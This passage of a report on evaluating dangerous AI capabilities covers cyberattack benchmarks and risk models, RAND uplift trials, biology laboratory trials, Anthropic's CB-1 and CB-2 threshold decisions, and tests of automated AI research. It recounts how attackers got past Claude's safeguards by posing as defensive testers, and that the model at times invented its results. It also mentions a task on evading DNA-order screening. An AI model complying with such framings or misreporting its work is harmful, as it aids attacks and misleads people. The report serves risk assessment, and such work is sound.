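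The model succeeded 40 per cent of the time at operational security, which includes avoiding detection, and 30 per cent at developing malware. It managed 11 per cent at reconnaissance and 6 per cent at exploiting vulnerabilities. Operational security matters mainly for installation and for command and control, which together take less than a tenth of an average attack's resources. Weaponisation, the stage that takes the most resources, can require both developing malware and writing exploits. The model was much better at the first than the second, so the scores don't show how much it would reduce the resources needed for that stage.

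The framework was meant to produce a "cost differential score" showing how much a model reduces an attacker's costs, but the published results are success rates and a colour-coded chart of possible savings. Success rates are a poor measure of savings, because a model that fails a task may still have done half the work for a person, or may have wasted their time. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model would not give attackers breakthrough capabilities, and that AI at that time mainly increased the speed and scale of attacks.

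Later models have far surpassed the one that verdict applied to, but the comparison between stages is still useful. Rodriguez and colleagues found that most cyber evaluations concentrated on exploiting flaws and neglected evasion and persistence. Their own tests included evasion, which The Last Ones did not score. Google DeepMind (2025) presented the framework as covering every phase of an attack. It covers them with separate challenges, and no model had to carry one attack through all seven stages.

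Interpreting a set of scores also requires a threshold. Irregular suggests plotting a model's success rate against task difficulty and taking the level at which the curve crosses a chosen rate, such as 10 per cent. Gemini succeeded on 100 per cent of trivial tasks, 50 per cent of easy ones, 14 per cent of medium ones and 8 per cent of hard ones. The same results therefore put its capability level at medium with a threshold of 10 per cent, hard with 5 per cent and easy with 25 per cent.

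Irregular adds that attackers can usually carry out a threat with any of several combinations of capabilities, and that a model is dangerous if it has all the capabilities in any one of them. A model that fails one test may therefore still be dangerous by another route, as Barnett and Thiergart warn.

### From a benchmark score to a yearly loss

Even a perfect set of component scores doesn't say how much harm to expect. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, try to supply that number for nine kinds of attack. Their project, led by the organisation SaferAI, uses the formula

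yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success.

In one scenario, criminal groups of about ten people break into small and medium-sized companies, steal their data and encrypt their files for ransom. Without AI, the best estimates are 10 groups, 200 attempts each per year, a 6.4 per cent success rate and about $0.8 million of damage per success. Multiplying these gives $102 million of damage a year.

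In the model, the success rate is itself the product of the probabilities of eleven steps, all of them required and two treated as certain. Murray and colleagues ask for the probability of each step given success at the previous one. This follows the product rule more closely than multiplying the results of separate tests. They treat each step as either passed or failed and leave out alternative routes, simplifications that led to underestimates in the experiment by Højmark and colleagues.

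The estimators use benchmarks when they reconsider each number for an attacker with a capable AI model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55 per cent on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks. The table shows how that score affects the estimates for the step in which the attackers encrypt the victim's files, and then for the total loss.

| Stage of the calculation | Result | Judgement involved |
|---|---|---|
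| Published score | 55% of 37 tasks, or about 20 tasks | Anthropic left out tasks it could not run |
| Score on the full set | 20 of 42 tasks, or 48% | The model would have failed all five missing tasks |
| Hardest task solved | The 20th easiest, which took the fastest human team 45 minutes | The model solves every easier task and no harder one |
| Nearest task used in the risk model | The 19th easiest, at 43 minutes | Ten selected tasks can represent the whole benchmark |
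| Chance of passing the encryption step | Most likely 82%, compared with 80% without AI | What this puzzle-solving skill is worth in a real attack |
| Total yearly loss | Most likely $103 million; 90% range $8.8 million to $1.75 billion | All the other estimates, and the way they combine |

The simplification in the third row is wrong in detail. The model solved 14 per cent of the hardest group of tasks but only half of the middle group, so it did not solve the tasks strictly in order of difficulty. Murray and colleagues tried three ways of converting the score and got nearly the same marker each time, which suggests that the simplification introduces little error.

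The fifth row requires the largest assumption, because no data connect Cybench scores to success in real attacks. For some steps, the connection is hard to see. For example, the model uses Cybench to estimate how well criminals negotiate a ransom, on the theory that encryption skills might affect their bargaining position. Murray and colleagues admit that neither of their benchmarks is ideal for this.

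The $103 million total isn't comparable with the $102 million for a world without AI, because the $102 million is a simple product of best estimates and the $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution. Their similarity therefore doesn't show that AI made no difference. Multiplying the most likely values of the individual steps gives a success rate of about 11 per cent with AI, compared with 6.4 per cent without. But in the full simulation, the most likely success rate with AI is 1.6 per cent, with a range from 0.4 to 15 per cent. Murray and colleagues compare averages when they calculate uplift.

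The results also depend on who makes the estimates. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed to take part assessed only this ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different experts. They also used it for the table's figures, so the model whose score starts the calculation was also the source of most of the later estimates. Its probabilities were on average within 6 per cent of the human experts', but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. The human experts' figures for the increase in total risk were much higher than the model's, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

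In the simulation, current AI reduced expected losses in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' belief that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But the simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the baseline's, which cut off the rare, very expensive attacks and lowered the average. The apparent benefit could therefore come largely from the narrower ranges.

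Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The method's main strength is that two people who disagree about the total can find the specific estimate they disagree on. It can also describe models that don't exist yet, which no end-to-end test can do. Its weakest parts are the estimates of what a test score means for a real step, and end-to-end tests could help check those. If an agent completed eight of the eleven steps in a range, its success rate would give a measured value for those eight together, at least against undefended targets.

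### Chatbots, agents and RAND's two studies

Researchers can also check expert estimates of what holds attackers back by having people attempt an attack. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run at RAND for the AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants had eight hours to work on cybersecurity challenges that included three end-to-end attack chains, and half of them could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

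The trial generally found no statistically significant uplift in completing the chains. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI, so completion rates on those chains were a poor measure of how much the models had helped. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for people with technical backgrounds, but these estimates are uncertain.

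The results for individual questions were more informative. Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the chatbot gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, without making them much better at the later questions. Refusals slowed people down. Half of those with AI access had at least one query refused, and 40 per cent of this group needed three or more follow-ups. The researchers recommended that future measurements focus on bottleneck tasks, where a small improvement could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

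In April 2026, RAND researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that showed no real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

A list of bottlenecks based on the first study would have been out of date within months. With a chatbot, a novice still has to enter the commands, understand the output and keep going after repeated failures. An agent does all of this itself, so the difficulties that stopped most participants hardly affect it. An evaluator would have seen this change at once by rerunning the whole chains with an agent, but would have missed it by continuing to test only how well models explain things to beginners.

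The second study used newer models as well as a different way of running them, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed. Giving the newer models to people as chatbots, and running the older ones as agents, would separate the two effects. The second study also had no novices. RAND infers that anyone able to install Claude Code could get the same results, which is plausible given how simple the prompts were. In one case, a model used progress that another model had left on the target, so not every run had a clean start. And nobody was actively defending the targets.

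Progress on a single stage can also move the bottlenecks. Suppose a model cut the cost of weaponisation by 90 per cent and left everything else in Rodriguez and colleagues' table unchanged. Exploitation would rise from 9.8 to about 14 per cent of the smaller total, and delivery from 8.3 to about 12 per cent. Both averages would then be above the 10 per cent line, although neither stage had become harder. An evaluator using this method therefore has to redo the cost analysis whenever models improve, separately for people with chatbots and for agents.

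### A real espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected that September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The law firm Paul, Weiss writes in its summary, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, that the attackers got around Claude's safeguards by convincing it that it was running defensive tests for a security company, and that Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation independently.

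The human attackers chose the targets and built the system that directed Claude. Claude did most of the reconnaissance, found and exploited weaknesses, moved through the networks and sorted the data it collected. The attackers made a few important decisions along the way, such as whether to move from reconnaissance to a break-in and which data to take. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded. Claude sometimes overstated its findings or invented results, so the attackers had to check its claims.

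Rodriguez and colleagues' cost analysis correctly identified reconnaissance as a stage where AI would matter. It was the second most expensive stage in their survey, and in this campaign a model did nearly all of it. Their conclusion that AI mainly adds speed and scale also fits the campaign. If people did only 10 to 20 per cent of the work, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations, provided the model's share needed no supervision.

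Weaponisation, the most expensive stage in the survey, fits the cost analysis less well. The attackers relied mainly on publicly available hacking tools and wrote little malicious software of their own, although building the system around Claude took skilled work. An evaluator following the cost analysis would have tested weaponisation first, but a model that failed every test of malware development could still have been useful to these attackers.

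An analysis based on cost could easily miss the checking and the approvals. Approving a break-in may take a skilled person a few minutes, far below the 10 per cent line, yet in this campaign the attack did not proceed without it. Anthropic's self-reported account of a single operation can't show whether Claude needed those approvals to succeed or the attackers simply wanted to stay in control. An end-to-end test without human approvals could help distinguish these explanations.

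## Biological misuse: knowledge tests, laboratory trials and the limits of safe simulation

In a cyber range, an agent can attack a whole network that exists only for the test. Nobody has an equivalent for biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing and producing them, and a realistic rehearsal would endanger participants and the public even if it were legal. A successful one would also leave behind people who know how to make a weapon and a record of how they did it.

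Evaluators therefore test parts of the pathway with proxy tasks, and the results are mixed. On written virology tests, the best models score far above experts. But in the largest public laboratory trial, novices with AI models completed the main sequence of tasks no more often than novices with only the internet. Developers still have to choose safeguards for each new model.

### Written tests and what experts score on them

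Some written component tests measure knowledge. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, for example, covers knowledge that may be related to what malicious actors want, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Other tests, such as ProtocolQA, measure troubleshooting with questions about how to correct a faulty laboratory procedure. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) contains the kind of practical questions that come up during laboratory work, some about images.

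Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, note that leading models outperform experts on tests of biological knowledge, protocol development and troubleshooting. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model released on 1 September, reports a score of 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), while experts averaged 0.221.

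The experts' low average makes it risky to use the test to rule out a threat. They can presumably do practical virology, yet they got most of the questions wrong, so a person evidently doesn't need a high score to do the work. Models may fail for different reasons than people do, but a model with a low score might still be able to help someone.

A high score doesn't establish uplift either. Hong and colleagues point out that experts wrote the questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong or incomplete. Laboratory work also depends on manual skill and visual judgements, such as whether cells look healthy, which people may learn better from a demonstration than from text.

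Small differences between models' scores on such tests mean little. When Anthropic updated its version of the VCT, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their ranking although neither model had changed.

### OpenAI's stage-by-stage study of 2024

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) was an early attempt to cover the whole pathway without laboratory work. It divided the pathway into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Fifty biology experts with doctorates and 50 people with at least one university biology course did a research task for each stage. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 used a research version that didn't refuse dangerous questions.

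Specialists marked the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used the model. Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. Neither difference was statistically significant, but a study of this size could detect only very large effects. Testing the stages separately showed that students with GPT-4 scored as well as experts without it on magnification and formulation, a detail that an overall score would have hidden.

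OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8, its provisional level for concern. On almost every task, more people reached that level with GPT-4 than without it, but the differences were again not statistically significant. OpenAI conceded that it didn't know how large an increase would be meaningful.

To avoid teaching anyone a complete method, OpenAI used a different process and biological agent for each of the five stages, so a participant's answers could not be combined into a plan. This made the study safer, but it also meant that no participant had to use the result of one stage in the next.

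Nobody made anything in OpenAI's study, and OpenAI stressed that information alone is not enough to create a biological threat. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought that even the study's cautious conclusion, "at most a mild uplift", might overstate the results. He had the same concern about a RAND study that had small groups plan an attack and concluded that language models do not increase the risk of one. The groups only planned, so the study could not show whether a model helps with laboratory work.

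### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Active Site, tested laboratory work directly. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience worked in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

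The participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols, and the participants had to pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

The trial had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling genetic material (cloning), producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together they model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers called the cell, cloning and virus tasks the core sequence. Before the trial began, they registered completion of all three as the main outcome.

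| Outcome | Internet and AI | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Completed the cell task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Completed the cell task, regular attenders only | 79.7% (51 of 64) | 62.5% (40 of 64) | 0.025 |

The P value is the probability of a difference at least this favourable to the AI group if the models had no effect. By the usual standard of 0.05, the only significant result in the table is the last one, which leaves out people who missed too many sessions. This result is weak evidence on its own because the researchers tested four tasks this way, and four independent tests would produce at least one P value of 0.025 or lower about 10 per cent of the time by chance.

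The models helped least with cloning. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells. For cloning, they needed the models to analyse genetic sequences and recommend materials, and the models often got these wrong. The AI group made its first requests for materials sooner than the other group, but both groups requested the correct materials at similar rates.

Weak elicitation may explain part of the result. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models before the trial, yet 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis. However, heavier users were not significantly more successful at the cell task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to think the models were less useful, while the internet group increasingly believed the models would have helped them.

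More than half of the novices in the trial managed cell culture with the internet alone, although the researchers had expected it to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. An evaluator who relied on that expectation would have concentrated on a step that stops far fewer people than cloning or virus production.

### Two readings of the same trial

The trial found no uplift in completing the whole sequence. The ratio U was 0.79, meaning that people with AI were slightly less likely to finish. But only nine people finished, and if two more in the AI group had done so, U would have been 1.18. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

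The results for individual tasks suggest a modest benefit. The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks, all except cloning. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that combined the five tasks and allowed for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that access to AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Under the model, the probability that AI helps at all is 85.5 per cent.

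Both intervals happen to end at 2.62, but the limits concern different things. The per-task estimate makes it unlikely that AI multiplies the chance of success at one typical task by more than 2.62. It does not limit uplift for a whole project, because small gains can multiply. If AI made each of three required, independent tasks 1.42 times as likely to succeed, success at all three would become 2.9 times as likely. Hong and colleagues' model does not assume independence, since the same skilled people tend to pass several tasks. Its estimate for the core sequence is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

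This estimate is above 1 although the raw ratio for the same sequence is below 1, because the statistical model also uses data from tasks that many more people completed. That is reasonable if AI helps with all the tasks to a similar degree. But if AI helps with cell culture and not with cloning, and cloning is the step that stops people, the extra data make AI look more useful than it is.

Neither reading comes from a true end-to-end test. The organisers supplied ready-made genetic material for the virus task, so participants did not have to use what they had produced in the cloning task. A participant who completed the core sequence had therefore passed three separate tests. The trial also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and it stopped long before the later stages in OpenAI's list. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding from the trial that participants could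 have carried out a complete project alone.

### How many people a trial needs

The researchers had planned for a much higher success rate. They assumed that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would complete the core sequence. At those rates, a trial with about 75 people per group would have had 90 per cent power, meaning a 90 per cent chance of a statistically significant result. Experts and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, predicted lower rates of 12 and 27 per cent, which were still far too high.

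For a trial that compares two success rates, p₁ without the model and p₂ with it, the approximate number of people needed in each group is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

Here z₁ sets how strict the test is and z₂ sets its power. For the usual 5 per cent two-sided test, z₁ is 1.96, and for 80 per cent power, z₂ is 0.84. Suppose the model raises the success rate from 5 to 10 per cent. The sum in square brackets is then 0.0475 + 0.09 = 0.1375, and dividing it by 0.05² gives 55. Multiplying by (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 7.8, gives about 430 people in each group.

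The same formula shows how the number changes with the two rates:

| Success rate without AI | Success rate with AI | U | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2 | about 2,300 |
| 5% | 10% | 2 | about 430 |
| 5% | 15% | 3 | about 140 |
| 5% | 25% | 5 | about 46 |
| 55% | 69% | 1.25 | about 185 |

Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which checks only for an improvement. Such a test would need about 340 people per group to detect the rise from 5 to 10 per cent, still more than four times as many as they had. They calculated that their trial had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

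A fivefold effect would have been much easier to detect. If 5 per cent of people succeed unaided, detecting it with the 95 per cent power that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend takes about 76 people per group, almost exactly the size of this trial. The result therefore offers some reassurance to a developer who considers only a fivefold uplift dangerous, at least for these models and participants, but not to one worried about a doubling.

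Larger trials would be very expensive. The 153 participants had nearly 24,000 hours of scheduled laboratory time in total, and a trial of the same length with 430 people in each group would need about 134,000 hours.

### Partial progress and shorter sequences

Scoring how far each person got can yield more information from a small trial. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group completed every step except the final one in cloning. A statistical model of this progress put the probability that AI helped at between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task.

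The 21 steps do not provide independent evidence, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four. An early advantage in getting people started would show up again at every later step. Progress also matters only if it helps someone finish the work. Someone who gets stuck at cloning after four weeks instead of six is no closer to having a virus, unless the extra two weeks help them get past it.

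Progress scores work best when the evaluator places milestones at points that some participants reach and others do not. Hong and colleagues registered one milestone per task in advance, but most came too late to distinguish participants who had made a good start from those who had made none. The 22 steps separated these two groups better.

Evaluators could instead run a shorter sequence that more people can finish. A trial of the cell task alone would need about 185 people per group to detect a difference about as large as the one observed (last row of the table), and it could finish sooner. But this task is easy to study because most people can do it, and a threat assessment depends more on harder tasks. A short trial would be more useful if novices started partway through the full sequence with correct materials and attempted only a section that includes a known bottleneck, though this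 would not test whether they could have reached that point.

A shorter trial would also produce results sooner. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, in the trial's seventh week, and Claude Opus 4.1 came out four days before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, almost six months after the last session. They caution that newer models and tools, including software specialised for biology, could give different results, and that novices will probably get better at using them.

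### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, three weeks after Mythos 5.1. That was too little time for a trial on the scale of Hong and colleagues'. Anthropic had to decide whether the new model reached either of two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then use a known weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce specialists whose absence now stops even well-resourced teams from developing new weapons.

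Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. The argument is mainly a comparison. Across Anthropic's tests, Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1, and it did not improve on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. The evidence about Mythos 5.1 therefore carries much of the weight:

| Evidence | Kind of test | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
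|---|---|---|
| VCT | Component, written | 0.58; experts averaged 0.221 |
| Design task on evading the safety screening of DNA orders | Component, computer-based | Met all criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens |
| Two virology planning tasks | Long-form, computer-based | 0.81 and 0.87; Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable |
| Attack planning by biology experts with the model | Human exercise | Median uplift rating of 2 out of 4 |
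| Attack planning by Anthropic's science fellows | Human exercise | Plans only marginally feasible |
| Planning a defence against a crop disease | Human exercise | Graders could not reliably tell specialists' work from generalists' |

Anthropic also used two component tests of how well a model can predict or design the function of biological sequences. One of them included scores from 57 skilled people for comparison.

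The long-form tasks come closest to an end-to-end test, and Anthropic calls their results "end-to-end" scores. They cover the design of a complete process for acquiring a pathogen, but the model works only on a computer. The human exercises covered more of the pathway, also on paper. Anthropic lists uplift trials among its methods, but these exercises had no group working without the model, so they can't be used to estimate U. Under its policy, Anthropic may omit uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, since the results would be unlikely to change its assessment.

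### Why one threshold counted as reached and the other did not

Anthropic wrote that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes the CB-1 threshold, and that it treats its models as having passed as a precaution. It did not claim to have shown that novices could make a weapon. High scores on written and long-form tests are enough to justify this precaution, because they mean the tests can no longer rule the threat out. Anthropic then applies safeguards such as classifiers that block dangerous requests. The laboratory trial gives some reason to think the precaution is excessive, but it tested much older models.

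The CB-2 decision needs stronger support, because here Anthropic concluded that the model falls short. Anthropic relied mainly on weaknesses that experts observed. Mythos 5.1 rarely produced new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made errors that take considerable expertise to catch. Reviewers found quantities wrong by a factor of ten and figures that turned out to be guesses. No expert gave the model the highest score on the scale, which means equal to a world-leading specialist.

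These ratings came from a small panel. Two chemistry experts considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it zero. The biologists were more consistent, and those who had tested both models rated Mythos 5.1 no better than Mythos 5.

The crop disease exercise gives some evidence in the other direction. Frontier Design Group, an outside evaluator, paired five biologists with people skilled in using language models and gave each pair 16 hours to write a defensive plan. Two of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were generalists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the best generalist team beat one of them on every measure. Anthropic and Frontier Design Group concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise in this scenario. This is relevant to CB-2, which is about replacing scarce experts, but five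 teams writing a plan can't show whether the plan, or an attack, would work.

How much the model's errors protect against misuse depends on who is using it. Anthropic observed that people who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of the mistakes, while others carried them into later steps. A well-resourced team, the actor in the CB-2 definition, would probably have some biologists competent to check the model's work. The errors therefore give more reason to doubt that a novice would succeed than that such a team would.

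In June 2026, Anthropic called its CB-2 judgement on Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for earlier models, and said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic also intends to drop the DNA screening test, because the automatic scoring may reject valid designs and accept ones that would not work. A component test with both faults cannot show whether a model has the capability being tested.

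### Objections to the decision

In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objects to the CB-2 threshold, which Anthropic revised in 2026 to refer to the scarcity of top experts. He considers the new version strictly harder to reach, and he objects that a system card called the change a clarification. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports his objection to that word, since it lists an "updated threshold" for novel weapons among the changes to the company's policy.

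His main argument is that Anthropic assumes a single bottleneck. He thinks a well-funded state might succeed with a group of good but not exceptional virologists, and that many smaller obstacles together make such projects difficult. If he is right, a model could be dangerous without replacing any leading specialist, because small gains against several obstacles could add up to a large gain for the whole project. A test of whether the model equals a world-leading expert would miss this.

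Anthropic's safeguards are a partial answer to this objection. Although Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 had not reached CB-2, it released the model with the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the general-release versions of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. An error about the threshold would therefore do less damage than it would without them. But this protection depends on how well the safeguards work, and vetted life scientists can get access to Mythos 5.1 with fewer restrictions.

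In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz had also asked why Fable 5 needed stricter biological classifiers than Opus 5, when Opus 5 looked marginally better than Mythos 5 at virology. According to him, Anthropic's explanation was that Opus 5 wasted effort checking its own work and misjudged how much a task required. The two models' VCT scores can't settle the question, because which model scores higher depends on the version of the test. Anthropic removed the difference for Opus 5.5 by applying the stricter safeguards.

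A further risk of relying on comparisons is that a series of modest gains can cross a threshold without any one comparison looking alarming, especially when the series starts from a model whose status was already unclear. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 modestly more capable than Mythos 5, and Opus 5.5 only modestly different from Mythos 5.1. Anthropic reduces this risk by repeating its tests on new models and looking for specific weaknesses each time. For Opus 5.5, it also used outside evaluators, including Frontier Design and METR (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). But written tests on which models already far outscore experts can't show how much closer each new model brings a novice to success in a laboratory.

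## Automated AI research: fast on single tasks, harder to judge as a whole

AI companies use their current models to help develop the next ones. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by the Georgetown University think tank CSET on an expert workshop it held in July 2025, describes two views of this practice. Some observers expect it to lead to full automation, with capabilities rising quickly and people becoming less able to understand and control the systems. Others think AI is a mundane addition to the software tools researchers already use.

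Developers treat automated AI research as an indirect threat because it could make every other dangerous capability arrive sooner, leaving less time to test models and build safeguards. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) adds that if models built their own successors, the rare misbehaviour of today's models could compound from one generation to the next until people lost control. Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its successor without human help, and says it has not reached that point.

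The whole pathway has four steps: choosing a question worth answering, running experiments, judging what the results mean, and using whatever works to build the next model. AI companies can already do all of this with human staff, so the evaluator mainly wants to know how much faster AI makes the process.

### Tasks with a fixed score

METR's RE-Bench, an early test of the second step, compares AI agents with human experts on seven engineering problems from machine learning research. Both work under time limits, and software scores their solutions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists it among a dozen or so tests of the same type. Automatic scoring makes these tests objective, repeatable and cheap, but limits them to work for which someone can define success in advance.

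Anthropic runs a test of this type on every model it releases. The model gets code that trains a small AI model and must make that code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic reported all the figures itself.

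A training run that took an hour with the original code would take 20 minutes after a 3-fold speed-up and about 70 seconds after a 52-fold one. Anthropic warns against reading the result as a speed-up of real training, because the figure depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was. Comparing models with each other, and with a person working on the same code, is more informative.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that models score near the maximum on the company's best task-based evaluations of automated research. Scores this high make the evaluations less useful for ruling out the threat.

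Judgement is harder to test in this way. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared the model's idea with the researcher's. It preferred the best model's idea 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. But Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was already strong, it preferred the models' ideas only about 20 per cent of the time.

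Anthropic also had agents work on a longer project, an open problem about whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a performance gap that a method closed. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The agents could always check their progress against a score, which researchers working on an open question often lack.

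### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues, a Princeton-led group, wanted to test research without such a number. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but not yet public. One question concerned the personas language models adopt. The other asked how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model have changed in character. An agent had to answer each question and write a paper, which the original authors then graded as they would a conference submission. The researchers call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the question.

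Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, further credit for experiments, a virtual machine and access to the open web. The agents did all the engineering, reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft.

The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled their own early ideas, but that the experiments didn't support the conclusions. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other discarded six approaches within fourteen hours, after small tests on artificial data, then wrote a paper arguing that no method of the kind it was looking for would work.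 Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

The agents could also recognise many of the faults. They used a separate AI reviewer, which never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds and raised many of the criticisms that the authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again with a better design. Separate tests of coding and reviewing would have missed this failure, which was in how the agents responded to the reviews.

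Two rejections are very little evidence of how often agents would succeed. If the papers were a random sample of research questions, two failures out of two would be compatible with a success rate of up to 78 per cent. A rerun of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own scaffold, produced similar faults, which makes it less likely that the faults came only from Opus 4.8 or its scaffold. The researchers could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do advanced AI research.

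The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and they disclose this as a possible bias. Blind review would remove the graders' bias but has worse problems. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer could also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that were accepted.

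Even a shadow evaluation covers only the middle of the pathway. People supplied the question, and nobody used the answer to improve a model.

### Amdahl's law

A 52-fold speed-up on one task can make a much smaller difference to a whole project. Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, shows how much smaller. If a share u of the work does not get faster and the rest gets s times faster, the speed-up of the whole is

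1 / (u + (1 − u) / s).

Suppose a project takes 100 days. Researchers spend 30 of them deciding what to try and judging the results, and 70 writing code and running experiments. If AI makes the second part ten times faster, that part takes 7 days and the whole project takes 37, which is 2.7 times faster. Even if AI makes the second part instantaneous, the project still takes 30 days, so the overall speedup can't exceed 100/30, or about 3.3 times. This limit on pace from a slow step differs from the product rule for cyberattacks, in which a weak step lowers the chance of success.

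By Anthropic's count, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this overstates the real gain in productivity, and human review of the code has become a new bottleneck.

The limit of 3.3 holds only while the slow share stays at 30 per cent, a number chosen here for illustration. The table shows the overall speed-up for other shares:

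| Speed-up of the fast part | 30% of the work not accelerated | 15% not accelerated | 5% not accelerated |
|---|---|---|---|
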